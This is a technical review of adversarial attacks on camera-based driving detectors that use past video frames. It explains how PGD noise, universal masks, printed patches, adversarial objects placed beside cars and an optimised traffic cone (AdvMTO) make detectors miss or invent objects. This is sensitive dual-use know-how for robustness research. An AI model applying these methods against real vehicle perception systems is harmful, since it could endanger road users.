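# Adversarial Attacks on Object Detectors That Carry Features Across Video Frames

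## Object detectors that use past frames, and what an adversarial attack is

An object detector is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it with their positions. Self-driving cars use detectors to locate other vehicles and pedestrians. A *single-frame detector* uses only the current image, or the images that several cameras take at the same moment. A *multi-frame detector* also uses features from earlier frames of the video. Features are the intermediate arrays of numbers that a network computes from an image before it produces its output. The earlier frames, or whatever the detector keeps of them, are its *history*.

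An adversarial attack is a change to the image calculated to make the detector fail, for example by missing a car in plain view or reporting one on an empty road. The change can be too faint for a person to notice. These attacks work on both single-frame and multi-frame detectors. Whether using past frames makes a detector harder or easier to fool is an open question, and the answer depends in part on how the detector stores information from those frames and on what the attacker can change.

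### What a detector outputs and how researchers score it

In the simplest case, a detector outputs rectangles on the image, each with a class such as "car" and a confidence between 0 and 1. Detectors for driving often produce three-dimensional boxes instead, each with a position in metres relative to the vehicle, a size, an orientation, a velocity, and an attribute such as whether a car is parked or moving. To produce these from flat camera images, many detectors first build a *bird's-eye-view* (BEV) feature map, a grid over the ground in which each cell holds features for one small square of the surroundings. *BEVFormer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a grid of 200 × 200 cells, each about half a metre wide, with the vehicle at the centre.

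This literature often uses two driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. KITTI is older and smaller. Its object-detection part has 7,481 labelled training images, and researchers set aside some of these for validation because the rules forbid repeated runs on the official test set. nuScenes has 1,000 scenes of about 20 seconds each, recorded by six cameras that together cover the full circle around the car. Each camera records 12 images a second, but people labelled only two moments per second. The labels comprise 1.4 million boxes in ten classes, and the official split has 700 scenes for training, 150 for validation and 150 for testing.

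Detectors are usually scored by mean average precision (mAP). Average precision summarizes, over all confidence thresholds, what fraction of the reported objects are real and what fraction of the real objects the detector reports. It is calculated for each class, and mAP is the mean over classes. A reported object counts as correct when it matches a real one, but the matching criterion varies. For rectangles in an image, researchers measure the overlap between the reported and true rectangles. The nuScenes benchmark uses the distance between the two objects' centres on the ground plane.

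mAP scores from different papers may not be comparable, even on the same dataset. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection*, Pavlitskaya, Polley and colleagues (2022) used nuScenes images from one camera at a time and predicted rectangles around cars and pedestrians only. Their car detector reached an average precision of 73.2%. BEVFormer reached an mAP of 41.6% on the nuScenes validation set, but it had the much harder task of detecting ten classes in three dimensions.

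nuScenes also has a composite measure, the nuScenes detection score (NDS):

$$\text{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\Big[\,5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{e}\big(1-\min(1,e)\big)\Big]$$

The sum runs over five average errors $e$ of the correctly matched boxes: position, size, orientation, velocity and attribute. Half of the score is therefore mAP, and each error term can contribute up to a tenth. Past frames improve the velocity term most.

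### Why one image can be too little

A car that is mostly hidden behind a van may have been in full view half a second earlier. Li and colleagues measured how much past frames help in such cases by comparing BEVFormer with BEVFormer-S, a version of the same detector that doesn't use them. For objects that were at most 40% visible, BEVFormer's detection rate was more than six percentage points higher.

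Motion blur is another reason to use more than one frame. *Flow-Guided Feature Aggregation for Video Object Detection* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) shows a video of a cat in which blur weakens one frame's features so much that a single-frame detector misses the cat. The frames ten steps earlier and ten steps later still give a strong response. The paper's single-frame baseline scored 82.4% mAP on slow objects and 51.4% on fast ones. In *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added artificial motion blur to driving scenes from nuScenes, and the mAP of FCOS3D, a single-frame detector, fell from 29.8% to 7.4%.

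Past frames help most clearly with estimating velocity, because a still image shows where a car is but gives only hints of how fast it is moving. BEVFormer-S, which doesn't use past frames, misjudged speeds by 0.80 metres per second on average, compared with 0.39 for BEVFormer, which does.

### Four ways of carrying features forward

The earliest video methods ran a single-frame detector on each frame, linked the resulting boxes into tracks, and then adjusted the boxes' confidence scores (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2019, *Looking Fast and Slow*). These detectors passed no features from one frame to the next. The four designs below do, and they differ in what they keep and for how long.

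**Late slow fusion.** Weber, Wald and Zöllner (2021), in *Temporal Feature Networks for CNN based Object Detection*, built a network that takes four images at once and predicts objects for the last one. Each image first goes through its own stem, a stack of ordinary two-dimensional convolutions. The four stems share the same weights but process their frames separately. Their features then enter dense blocks, groups of layers in which each layer receives the outputs of all the layers before it. The convolutions in these blocks are three-dimensional, with time as the third dimension, so each output value combines neighbouring pixels and neighbouring frames. Between the dense blocks, fusion blocks shrink the time dimension from four to one. The fusion is called "late" because these fusion blocks are towards the end of the network. The final layer resembles that of YOLOv2, a fast detector. For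 every position on a 32 × 18 grid and each of eight template boxes, it predicts a correction to the template, a confidence and the class values. This gives 4,608 candidate boxes, all for the newest image.

Weber and colleagues tried gaps of 200, 400 and 800 milliseconds between the images. The mAP was highest at 400 milliseconds (0.893), but it was nearly the same at 200 (0.892) and lower at 800 (0.863). Pavlitskaya and colleagues, who attacked this design a year later, spaced the frames 500 milliseconds apart, the same interval as between labelled nuScenes frames, so their detector uses frames from up to 1.5 seconds earlier.

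In the final comparison on KITTI, with no attack, the variant of this network whose fusion blocks use several parallel convolutions beat its counterpart that uses no past frames by 2.3 to 3.2 points of average precision, depending on the difficulty level. A variant with a simpler fusion step gained 2.6 points on easy objects and 0.6 on hard ones, but lost 0.4 on medium ones. Weber and colleagues call this a clear win for the temporal network, but the simpler variant's results support that claim only weakly.

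**Warping along optical flow.** Optical flow is a field of arrows that links each point of one video frame to the place of the same point in another frame. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Feature Flow for Video Recognition*, used it to save computation. Their method, DFF, runs the expensive feature network only on key frames, for instance on one frame in ten. For a frame $i$ in between, a cheap flow network compares the image with the preceding key frame $k$ and estimates two things: the arrow field $M$ and a scale field $S$ that corrects the strength of the features. Warping then produces the features $f_i$ of the current frame from the features $f_k$ of the key frame, location by location:

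$$f_i(p) = S(p)\cdot f_k\big(p + M(p)\big)$$

For each location $p$ in the current frame, the method follows the arrow $M(p)$ back to the key frame, reads the features there (interpolating between grid points) and multiplies them by the scale. The detection layers take the result as input. An in-between image therefore never passes through the feature network and affects the output only through the arrows and the scales. DFF ran up to ten times faster than frame-by-frame detection but lost a few percent in accuracy.

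Flow-guided feature aggregation (FGFA), the method behind the example of the blurred cat, uses the same warping to gain accuracy instead of speed. It has no key frames. Every frame gets features of its own, and the method warps the features of the ten frames before and the ten frames after onto the current frame $i$ and averages them:

$$\bar{f}_i = \sum_{j=i-10}^{i+10} w_{j\to i}\, f_{j\to i}$$

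The weights $w_{j\to i}$ add up to one at every location and are larger where the warped features resemble those of the current frame. FGFA raised mAP on fast objects from 51.4% to 57.6%. A plain average without arrows or adaptive weights scored 44.6%, worse than using no history, so careless use of past frames can reduce accuracy even without an attacker. FGFA also needs future frames, so in a moving car it could run only with a delay of ten frames, which is a third of a second or slightly more at ordinary video rates.

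**One earlier BEV map.** *BEVDet4D* (Huang and Huang, 2022) extends BEVDet, a single-frame detector that turns six camera images into a BEV map, by keeping the map from one earlier frame. Because the car moves between frames, a parked van would occupy different cells in the two maps. The method therefore shifts and rotates the old map until each cell covers the same piece of ground in both, passes both maps through a small extra encoder and stacks them. Later layers can then use the difference between the maps to estimate an object's movement. At inference, the earlier frame is about 1.25 seconds older than the current one. The method saves the earlier map before stacking, so that map holds information from only one frame.

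In the small version of the detector, the average velocity error fell from 0.909 to 0.337 metres per second and NDS rose from 39.2% to 47.6%. By the NDS formula, the lower velocity error accounts for 5.7 of those 8.4 points, while mAP rose by only 2.6 points, which accounts for 1.3. Two tests by Huang and Huang show that the benefit is easily lost. Stacking the maps without first aligning them lowered NDS to 37.6%, below the detector without history. Joining them only after the main BEV encoder, with few layers left to compare them, gave 39.4%, almost no gain.

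BEVDepth4D has the same arrangement. Its base detector, BEVDepth, uses laser-scanner measurements during training to learn to estimate depth (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection*). The "4D" marks the version with temporal fusion.

**A recurrent BEV memory.** BEVFormer also keeps a BEV map, but it keeps the finished map, the one that already contains history. At time $t$ the detector holds the map $B_{t-1}$ from the previous step and aligns it with the car's new position to get $B'_{t-1}$. It then builds the new map $B_t$ from a grid of learned vectors called queries, one per cell. In each of six layers, the query $Q_p$ for cell $p$ first collects information from the old map:

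$$\text{TSA}(Q_p, \{Q, B'_{t-1}\}) = \sum_{V \in \{Q,\, B'_{t-1}\}} \text{DeformAttn}(Q_p, p, V)$$

Deformable attention (DeformAttn) is a weighted sum over a few points near $p$. The network computes the positions of those points from both the queries and the old map, which allows for objects that have moved since the last frame. After temporal self-attention (TSA), the query collects features from the current camera images. Once all six layers have run, the detector passes $B_t$ to its detection layers and stores it for the next frame. The first frame of a video has no old map, so a second copy of the queries takes its place.

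A *BEV memory* is a map that the detector updates at each frame and passes to the next. Li and colleagues trained the detector on chains of four frames from a span of two seconds. In operation, the chain runs from the first frame of a video to the last, so the memory $B_t$ at frame $t$ depends, at least in principle, on that frame and all earlier ones.

### Perturbations and how an attacker finds them

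The change that an attacker makes to the input is called the *perturbation*. It comes in two forms. One is faint noise over the whole image, where no colour value of any pixel may change by more than a limit called the budget, written $\epsilon$ (epsilon). Digital images store each colour value as an integer from 0 to 255, and networks often receive these values divided by 255. A budget of 5/255 therefore allows a change of at most five steps up or down. A pixel with a red value of 120 ends up between 115 and 125, a change too small to see. Some papers leave out the division and write the same budget as $\epsilon = 5$.

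To find good noise within the budget, most researchers use projected gradient descent (PGD). It relies on the loss, the number that measures how far the detector's output lies from the correct answer. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the loss small. PGD leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to make the loss large. In the form that Xie and colleagues give, one step is

$$\mathbf{r}_{i+1} = \text{Proj}_{\epsilon}\big(\mathbf{r}_i + \alpha\,\text{sgn}(\nabla_{\mathbf{I}+\mathbf{r}_i}\mathcal{L})\big)$$

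Here $\mathbf{I}$ is the image, $\mathbf{r}_i$ the perturbation after $i$ steps and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. For each colour value, the gradient $\nabla$ gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The sign function keeps the direction and discards the size, so every value moves by the same small amount $\alpha$. The projection then cuts back any change that exceeds the budget. An older method, FGSM, takes only one such step. Repeating small steps usually does more damage because the gradient changes as the image changes.

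Very little noise can sharply lower a detector's score. Zhu and colleagues ran ten steps of PGD against BEVFormer, a bird's-eye-view detector, with a noise budget of 1/255 of the pixel range, and its mAP fell from 37.0% to 6.3%. Its *retained share*, the score under attack divided by the same detector's clean score, was about 17%. This ratio is useful for comparing detectors with different clean scores, as those with and without history nearly always have.

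An attack that only raises the loss does not control which kind of error the detector makes. Pavlitskaya and colleagues found that such noise mostly made their detector report objects that did not exist, since false detections raise the loss as effectively as missed objects. To make the detector miss real objects, they instead lowered the loss towards a label containing no objects. Other attacks target an object's reported position, orientation or velocity rather than its class.

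The other form of perturbation is the patch, a small region in which the attacker can choose any colours. A patch is visible, but it can be printed and stuck to an object, whereas adding noise requires access to the image data between the camera and the network. Pavlitskaya and colleagues used patches of 71 × 71 pixels, about 1% of the image. Xie and colleagues instead placed a patch at the centre of each object and scaled it with the object's size. The drop in score caused by one kind of patch is a poor guide to the drop caused by the other.

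Attacks also differ in how much the attacker must know beforehand. A *per-instance* perturbation fits one particular input, so to use it on the road, the attacker would need the exact image before the detector processes it. A *universal* perturbation is a single pattern that works on many inputs. To make one, the attacker adds the pattern to every image in a large collection, updates only the pattern, and then tests it on images outside the collection. Fooling a detector on many inputs with one pattern is harder than fooling it on one input, so a detector that withstands universal perturbations may still fail against per-instance ones.

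In a *white-box attack*, the attacker knows the detector's weights and can compute its gradients, as PGD requires. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker has access to neither, and commonly computes a perturbation on another detector in the hope that it transfers to the target. White-box results are close to the worst case, which researchers often want to know when comparing designs.

An attacker targeting a multi-frame detector must also choose which frames to alter. The detector has a *clean history* if the perturbation appears only in the current frame, and an *attacked history* if earlier frames contain it too. Some attacks are designed for sequences and exploit this choice.

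### What becomes of one altered frame

Suppose an attacker alters only one frame. Late slow fusion uses that frame in four successive predictions, first as the current image and then as progressively older history, after which it has no effect on later predictions. BEVDet4D uses it twice, first as the current frame and then about a second later through the map kept from it.

In DFF, the effect of an altered frame depends on whether it is a key frame. An altered key frame supplies the features for every frame until the next key frame, while an altered frame in between can only distort the motion arrows and scales computed for that frame. FGFA averages features from 21 frames and gives an altered frame a small weight if its features no longer resemble those of the current frame. If the altered frame is the current one, though, FGFA weights the clean neighbours by how closely their features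 resemble the altered ones.

BEVFormer has no fixed point at which an old frame drops out. The frame's traces may fade as the detector rewrites the map, but BEVFormer's equations don't guarantee this, so any fading has to be measured. Liu and colleagues studied a different recurrent detector, which uses a kind of memory called an LSTM. They observed that stored information slowly decayed over many updates, and they treated this as a defect to repair. For a detector under attack, such decay could be useful because it could also weaken the attack's effect.

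These data flows could make an attack either weaker or longer-lasting. Clean features from earlier frames could outweigh the corrupted ones, so an attacker who controls only the current frame would have less effect. Alternatively, the corrupted features could enter the store and spoil later outputs long after the attacker has stopped. Pavlitskaya and colleagues opened their study by asking whether history is "an inherent defense".

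## How attacks on multi-frame detectors are built

Against a single-frame detector, an attacker can change one image, or one set of images taken at the same time. With a multi-frame detector, the attacker also chooses what to put into the earlier frames and whether to account for the detector's use of them when computing the perturbation. A 2018 attack on video did not account for past frames, while a 2026 attack computes gradients through about twenty of them.

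### Attacking video one frame at a time

In 2018, the leading attack on object detectors, DAG, was slow to apply to every frame of a video because it optimised a separate perturbation for each image, which took about nine seconds. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection*, Wei, Liang and colleagues (2018) introduced UEA (Unified and Efficient Adversary), which replaced this optimisation with a generator, a neural network that takes a clean image and returns a perturbed one in about a hundredth of a second. Each image still gets its own perturbation, but the slow step, training the generator, happens only once.

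The training loss has terms that keep the perturbed image close to the original and a term that pushes the attacked detector towards wrong classes. Wei and colleagues added a term for the feature maps inside the detector:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Fea}} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\sum_{m} \big\| A_m \circ (X_m - R_m) \big\|_2\Big]$$

Here $X_m$ is the feature map in layer $m$, and $R_m$ is a map of random numbers fixed throughout training. The weights $A_m$ are large where the detector's output suggests an object, and $\circ$ multiplies the two maps cell by cell. Lowering this term drives the features of objects towards random values, which leaves later layers little information for detecting the objects.

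Attackers target features because many detectors start with the same kind of feature network. Wei and colleagues trained the generator against Faster-RCNN, which proposes regions of the image and then classifies each one. They also tested it on SSD300, which predicts boxes directly. Both detectors used VGG16 as their feature network. On still images, the generator fooled SSD300 much more often when it was trained with the feature term.

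For the video test, Wei and colleagues trained Faster-RCNN and SSD300 on ImageNet VID, a collection of short videos with 30 object classes, and altered every frame of the test videos. The mAP of Faster-RCNN fell from 0.43 to 0.03, and that of SSD300 from 0.50 to 0.06. Both are single-frame detectors, which processed each frame separately, so these early results on attacking video are not evidence about multi-frame detectors.

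Wei and colleagues argued that an attack that defeated a detector run on every frame would also defeat multi-frame detectors, because the per-frame detector was at least as accurate as the faster video methods. This doesn't follow, since accuracy on clean video is weak evidence of behaviour under attack. They also described methods such as DFF and FGFA as passing boxes between frames, but both pass features.

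Wei and colleagues' conclusion could still be right for an attacker who alters every frame. DFF takes its features from key frames, which UEA would also corrupt. FGFA averages the features of 21 frames, which would help if their errors cancelled out, but they might not, because UEA pushes the features of every frame towards the same random map $R_m$. Wei and colleagues didn't test either case.

### One pattern for every frame in the window

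Pavlitskaya and colleagues attacked the late slow fusion network, a detector that uses past frames and has a window of four images. To create a universal perturbation, they ran PGD on a single mask shared by all images, making 100 passes through the training data.

They made two further changes to PGD. They used Adam, a standard optimiser for training networks that adapts the step size for each value. They also kept the size of the gradient instead of only its sign, so that pixels with a strong influence on the prediction could move further than the rest. Adam probably undoes part of this, because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradient for that pixel. The pixels that still move further are mostly those whose gradient points the same way on many images, which is useful in a universal attack.

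The first noise attack by Pavlitskaya and colleagues maximised the loss and mostly produced false detections. Their only explanation was that the objective seems to favour adding object-like features over suppressing real ones. This may be because the network scores a fixed set of candidate boxes, far more than an image has objects. If the image shows ten cars, nearly all the candidates should have low confidence, and the attacker can raise the loss at any of them by increasing that confidence. Hiding the ten cars raises the loss at only a few candidates.

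They therefore changed the objective for the mask $m$:

$$\max_m\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+m),\,y\big) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \min_m\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+m),\,\varnothing\big)$$

On the left, the attack moves the output $f(x+m)$ away from the true label $y$ in any direction that raises the loss. On the right, it uses gradient descent to move the output towards $\varnothing$, a label with no objects. A falsely detected car raises this second loss, which is lowest when no candidate produces a detection. With this objective, the noise could suppress all the objects in an image.

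Two attacks with the same noise budget can also lower mAP by different amounts because one hides objects and the other invents them. A missed car always lowers average precision, because the detector can no longer find every real object, but an invented car lowers it only if the detector is more confident in it than in some of the real ones.

The published patch examples were made with the original objective of maximising the loss. On nuScenes, the detector tended to report a car inside the patch. On KITTI, the version trained on both cars and pedestrians tended to report a pedestrian there. Pavlitskaya and colleagues suspected that this difference came from the different shares of pedestrians in the two datasets. In one example, a patch also suppressed real objects elsewhere in the image.

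The attack uses a patch of 71 × 71 pixels, chosen after squares with sides of 31 and 51 pixels did less damage. Across the 33 positions tested, average precision changed by only a few percentage points from one position to another, which suggests that the patch doesn't have to lie on or next to the object it hides.

### How a frame changes its place in the window

In a sliding window, such as the one used in late slow fusion, each frame moves back one position with every prediction. Noise that works well on the newest frame may not work once that frame has moved back two positions, because the network processes the two positions differently.

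Li, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, measured this effect on C3D, a network that classifies the action in a 16-frame clip, such as a person applying lipstick. C3D doesn't locate objects, but it uses convolutions over time, as late slow fusion does, so the problem probably affects late slow fusion too.

The experiment used the test videos of UCF-101, a dataset of 101 human actions. For a given frame, Li, Song and colleagues cut 16 overlapping clips from the video so that the frame had a different position in each. They computed a perturbation for each clip separately and compared the parts applied to that frame. If position made no difference, these would be identical, with a correlation of 1. The average correlation between positions 5 and 9 was 0.39. Even when the frame moved by only one position, the correlation was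 between 0.32 and 0.47.

Two perturbations that look different can both work, so a low correlation doesn't prove that the attack fails. Li, Song and colleagues therefore also tested perturbations on clips that started later than the ones used to compute them. The success rate fell as the delay grew and recovered only when the delay approached the length of a full clip, where the perturbation nearly lines up with the next clip.

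An attacker on a live video stream usually can't align a perturbation with the clips that the classifier processes, because even someone who knows the network's weights may not know where a clip begins. Overlapping clips make this harder, since each frame belongs to several clips and no single alignment is right for all of them. A multi-frame detector in a car poses the same problem because its window moves forward with every prediction. Attacks on Deep Feature Flow (DFF) face a related difficulty, since an attacker who doesn't know which frames are key frames can't target them.

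Li, Song and colleagues proposed two solutions. One is a sequence of 16 noise patterns that the attacker plays in a loop. During training, they shifted the sequence by every possible number of frames, for example from $[p_1, p_2, \dots, p_{16}]$ to $[p_{16}, p_1, \dots, p_{15}]$, and required every shifted version to fool the classifier. The other is a single pattern that the attacker repeats on all 16 frames. Timing no longer matters because shifting the pattern changes nothing, but the attacker can't vary the noise over time. The repeated pattern worked well on some of the videos but not all.

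The shared mask of Pavlitskaya and colleagues resembles this repeated pattern, so it has no timing problem either. Some of their other tests do. To find out which frames matter most, they generated noise for only certain positions in the window, such as the image just before the current one. In a moving video, that image was the current one at the previous prediction, and noise made for its later position may not have worked in its earlier one. Such a test measures how much one prediction depends on one position in the window. It doesn't show that an attacker could sustain the effect from one prediction to the next.

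The timing problem also doesn't arise for single-frame detectors. A 2025 universal attack on Mask R-CNN, a detector in the same family as Faster-RCNN, treats video frame by frame, so it doesn't have to account for an image's position in the sequence.

### Perturbations that stay on an object in the scene

As a camera approaches a parked car, a sticker on the car grows in the image, moves across it and changes shape with the viewing angle. The sticker may also pass from one camera's view into another's. A pattern that stays at the same pixels in every frame therefore models the sticker poorly. In their 2023 study of bird's-eye-view detectors, Zhu and colleagues built a "3D consistent patch" that reproduces all of these changes.

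The patch has a size in metres and a position on the object. From the labelled 3D box of the object, Zhu and colleagues calculated where the four corners of the patch lie in space. A camera matrix $\mathcal{M}$ then gives the position of each corner $(x_p, y_p, z_p)$ in the image:

$$\begin{bmatrix} x_c \\ y_c \\ z_c \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} = \mathcal{M} \begin{bmatrix} x_p \\ y_p \\ z_p \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad p' = \left(\frac{x_c}{z_c},\ \frac{y_c}{z_c}\right)$$

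Dividing by the depth $z_c$ makes distant patches smaller, so a patch at 20 metres is half as wide in the image as it is at 10 metres. Each camera has its own matrix, so a patch in view of two cameras at once gets the right shape in both images.

The four projected corners form a quadrangle, and the method has to fill it with the colours of the patch. For each image pixel $(h_t, w_t)$ inside the quadrangle, it calculates the matching point $(h_s, w_s)$ on the flat patch:

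$$h_s = \frac{a_1 h_t + a_2 w_t + a_3}{a_7 h_t + a_8 w_t + 1}, \qquad w_s = \frac{a_4 h_t + a_5 w_t + a_6}{a_7 h_t + a_8 w_t + 1}$$

The four pairs of corners determine the eight coefficients. The method then interpolates the patch colours around $(h_s, w_s)$ to get the pixel's colour. Every step is differentiable, so the gradient of the loss passes back from the image pixels to the patch colours.

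For a whole scene, the attack looks for the patches with the highest average loss over time:

$$\max_{\mathbf{p}^{(i)}}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(\mathcal{A}(x_t^{(i)}, \mathbf{p}^{(i)})),\ \hat{y}_t^{(i)}\big)\Big]$$

In this formula, $\mathbf{p}^{(i)}$ is the set of patches for all the objects in scene $i$, and $x_t^{(i)}$ is the set of camera images at time $t$. The function $\mathcal{A}$ projects the patches into those images, $f_\theta$ is the detector, and $\hat{y}_t^{(i)}$ is the true label. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the frames $\mathcal{T}$ of the scene. The patches keep the same colours in every frame, so the attacker can't choose colours that work at only one moment.

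These patches are universal only across the frames of one scene, and the attacker needs a recording of that scene to optimise them. Zhu and colleagues also optimised patches for whole classes of objects, such as one pattern for all cars, over the entire dataset. Class patches are closer to what an attacker could prepare in advance. However, the geometry was less realistic in this version, because they pasted a flat square at the centre of each object and only resized it.

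Other attacks put the perturbation next to the target. *SABER* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) places an adversarial object on the ground beside a car to make the detector miss or misplace the car. The attacker doesn't need access to the car. The object starts as a plain upright cylinder, and the optimisation changes its shape and surface colours. In the standard test, it stands 10 centimetres from the car's right rear corner. It stays at the same place in the scene across frames, and a renderer draws it into each camera's image from the correct angle.

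Other objects can also block a real object from view. For each camera, SABER finds the labelled objects that overlap the inserted object in the image and lie between it and the camera. A segmentation network then outlines those objects, and SABER removes the part of the inserted object they hide. Without this step, the attack could use pixels where a real object in the same position would be hidden.

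The loss for the object has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ sums the detector's confidence at the target car's position. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}}$ is the negative distance between the predicted and true boxes, so lowering it pushes the predicted box away from the car. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}$ is the cosine similarity between the BEV features from the attacked images and those from the originals, so lowering it makes the two sets of features less alike. Like UEA, SABER attacks the features as well as the final output. UEA pulls the features towards a fixed random map, whereas SABER only pushes them away from their clean values, to cause false detections elsewhere in the scene.

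Even a harmless object next to a car hides part of the car. Li, Xiang and colleagues therefore repeated their tests with a plain grey cylinder in the same place and counted only the further loss in performance as the effect of the attack. They also built a physical version, optimising only its colours. In the scenes they show, the detector worked correctly with the grey cylinder, but with the adversarial one it misplaced a car in one scene and reported an extra car in another.

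Patches and objects that stay in the scene largely remove the timing problem. How they look in a frame depends on where the camera was, regardless of whether the detector later uses that frame as the newest image or as an old one. The attacker chooses the colours once and can't adjust them for individual frames.

The scene objective of Zhu and colleagues and the SABER loss are both written as functions of the current set of camera images, with no term for the detector's memory. When BEVFormer runs on video, a patch on a car will also have affected the features stored in memory from earlier frames. The formulas don't specify whether the gradient used to optimise the patch takes this effect into account.

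### Sending the loss back through the memory

*AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) builds its attack to account for the features the detector carries over from earlier frames. The adversarial object is a traffic cone that the detector is meant to miss. The paper represents the cone as 15,819 small flat disks, each with a position, size, orientation, opacity and colour. This method, 2D Gaussian splatting, lets a renderer draw the cone from any angle and trace each pixel back to the disks that produced it. The attack on BEVFormer changes only the disks' colours.

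Cui and colleagues took a current frame from the middle of a nuScenes scene and placed the cone 6.5 metres ahead of the car. They fixed the cone's position in the world and used the car's recorded movements to work out where it would have been in each earlier frame. They then drew it into the front camera's image in every frame where it was in view. The other past frames went through the detector unchanged. Each history was 17 to 22 frames long, and the detector started every one with an empty memory.

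For past frames $s_1, \dots, s_m$ and the current frame $t$, the memory and the output follow from this recurrence:

$$\mathbf{h}_j = \Phi_{\text{hist}}\big(\mathbf{h}_{j-1},\ \tilde{\mathbf{X}}_{s_j}(\mathcal{G}),\ \xi_{s_j}\big), \quad j = 1,\dots,m$$

$$\mathbf{y}_t = \Phi_{\text{cur}}\big(\mathbf{h}_m,\ \tilde{\mathbf{X}}_t(\mathcal{G}),\ \xi_t\big)$$

$\mathbf{h}_j$ is the BEV memory after the $j$-th past frame, and $\tilde{\mathbf{X}}_{s}(\mathcal{G})$ is the set of camera images from frame $s$ with the cone $\mathcal{G}$ drawn in. $\xi_s$ contains the car's position and the time. $\Phi_{\text{hist}}$ updates the memory, and $\Phi_{\text{cur}}$ produces the current output $\mathbf{y}_t$. The same cone appears in every line, so its colours affect the output through the current image and each past image that shows it.

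Cui and colleagues calculated the loss $\ell$ only at the current frame and sent its gradient back along all of these paths. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the colours $\mathbf{C}$ is

$$\frac{d\ell}{d\mathbf{C}} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \tilde{\mathbf{X}}_t}\frac{d\tilde{\mathbf{X}}_t}{d\mathbf{C}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \mathbf{h}_m}\left(\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_m}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{m-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{j+1}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_j}\right)\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_j}{\partial \tilde{\mathbf{X}}_{s_j}}\frac{d\tilde{\mathbf{X}}_{s_j}}{d\mathbf{C}}$$

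The term before the sum is the effect of the colours through the current image, the only term an attack on a single-frame detector would have. Each term in the sum belongs to one past frame. A change of colour alters that frame's image, which alters the memory at that step, and the product in brackets describes how the change passes through every later update to the output. If each update kept 80% of a change, about 11% would remain after ten updates, and the oldest frames would hardly influence the colours. If the updates kept nearly all of it, an old frame could matter almost as much as a recent one.

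To test whether the sum is worth computing, Cui and colleagues also ran a stop-gradient version, which leaves it out. The past frames still show the adversarial cone and the memory still contains its traces, but the optimisation treats the memory as a constant. It therefore adjusts the colours only for their effect in the current image, given what the past frames have left in the memory. The full gradient produced a somewhat stronger attack than stop-gradient when the adversarial cone also appeared in the past frames at test time.

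The detector produces many candidate boxes, and several may lie near the cone. Pushing down only the most confident one would let the next take its place. The loss for BEVFormer therefore uses a smooth version of the maximum,

$$L_\tau(\{x_j\}) = \tau \log \sum_j \exp(x_j/\tau), \qquad \tau = 0.25,$$

where $x_j$ is the raw score of candidate $j$ for the class "traffic cone". The highest score dominates the result, but others close to it count as well. The complete loss averages two versions of this quantity. One uses only the candidates within two metres of the cone, and the other uses all candidates but gives distant ones less weight.

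The colours of the cone may change by at most 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 20 steps out of 255. This is more than the 5 or 10 steps that Pavlitskaya and colleagues allowed for noise, but it applies only to the cone. Penalties keep the colours close to those of an ordinary cone, the white band white, and the changes smooth across the surface. The optimisation runs for 20 iterations, each averaging the gradients from 53 scenes. It produces one cone for many scenes, but the cone is specific to the detector.

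*AdvMTO* also covers BEVFusion and DeepInteraction, two detectors that combine cameras with a laser scanner. Their history consists of nine or ten earlier laser sweeps, which the system merges with the current sweep before the detector processes them, so there is no BEV memory to send gradients through. Cui and colleagues instead calculated which points on the cone the laser would have hit from the car's position at each earlier sweep. This is more complicated than copying the current points into the old sweeps, but a scanner that moves past a cone hits different parts of it each time. For these two detectors, Cui and colleagues also deformed the cone by up to 10 centimetres. They chose the deformation by testing 12 candidates, since the simulated laser involves yes-or-no steps that gradients can't pass through.

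The attack on BEVFormer by Cui and colleagues is limited because it optimises the loss at one chosen frame, and earlier frames matter only through their effect on that frame. The attack would count as a complete success if the detector missed a cone in that frame, even if it had reported the cone correctly half a second earlier. Zhu and colleagues instead average the loss over all frames of a scene, so their patches have to work throughout.

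## The view that past frames protect a detector

Zhu and colleagues end their study of bird's-eye-view detectors by suggesting that designers use past frames to make these detectors more robust. Xie and colleagues list the benefit of clean past frames among their four main findings. The two groups consider different attackers. In Xie and colleagues' study, the attacker alters only the current images, so the stored features still come from clean images and still show, for example, a car the attacker is trying to hide. In Zhu and colleagues' study, the attacker has to use a single fixed pattern, such as a printed patch, that fools the detector at many moments, each with a different history.

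### Clean frames as evidence

BEVDet4D is a good test case because Huang and Huang left all the modules of its single-frame counterpart, BEVDet, unchanged. It stacks feature maps from the previous and current frames, which have the same number of channels. So if an attacker alters only the current images, half of the channels that enter the main BEV encoder are free of the attack.

Xie and colleagues attacked BEVDet4D and BEVDepth4D in this way and compared them with BEVDet and BEVDepth. The detectors in each pair had the same image resolution, the same type of image network and almost the same number of weights. Xie and colleagues used both noise and patches on nuScenes-mini, a small part of nuScenes, and aimed each at either the objects' classes or their boxes (position, orientation and velocity). They generated the noise with PGD, using 1 to 50 steps of 0.1 and a limit of 5 on the change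 to each colour value, so the shorter runs could move a value only part of the way to the limit. The patch scale ranged from 0.1 to 0.4, relative to the object's size.

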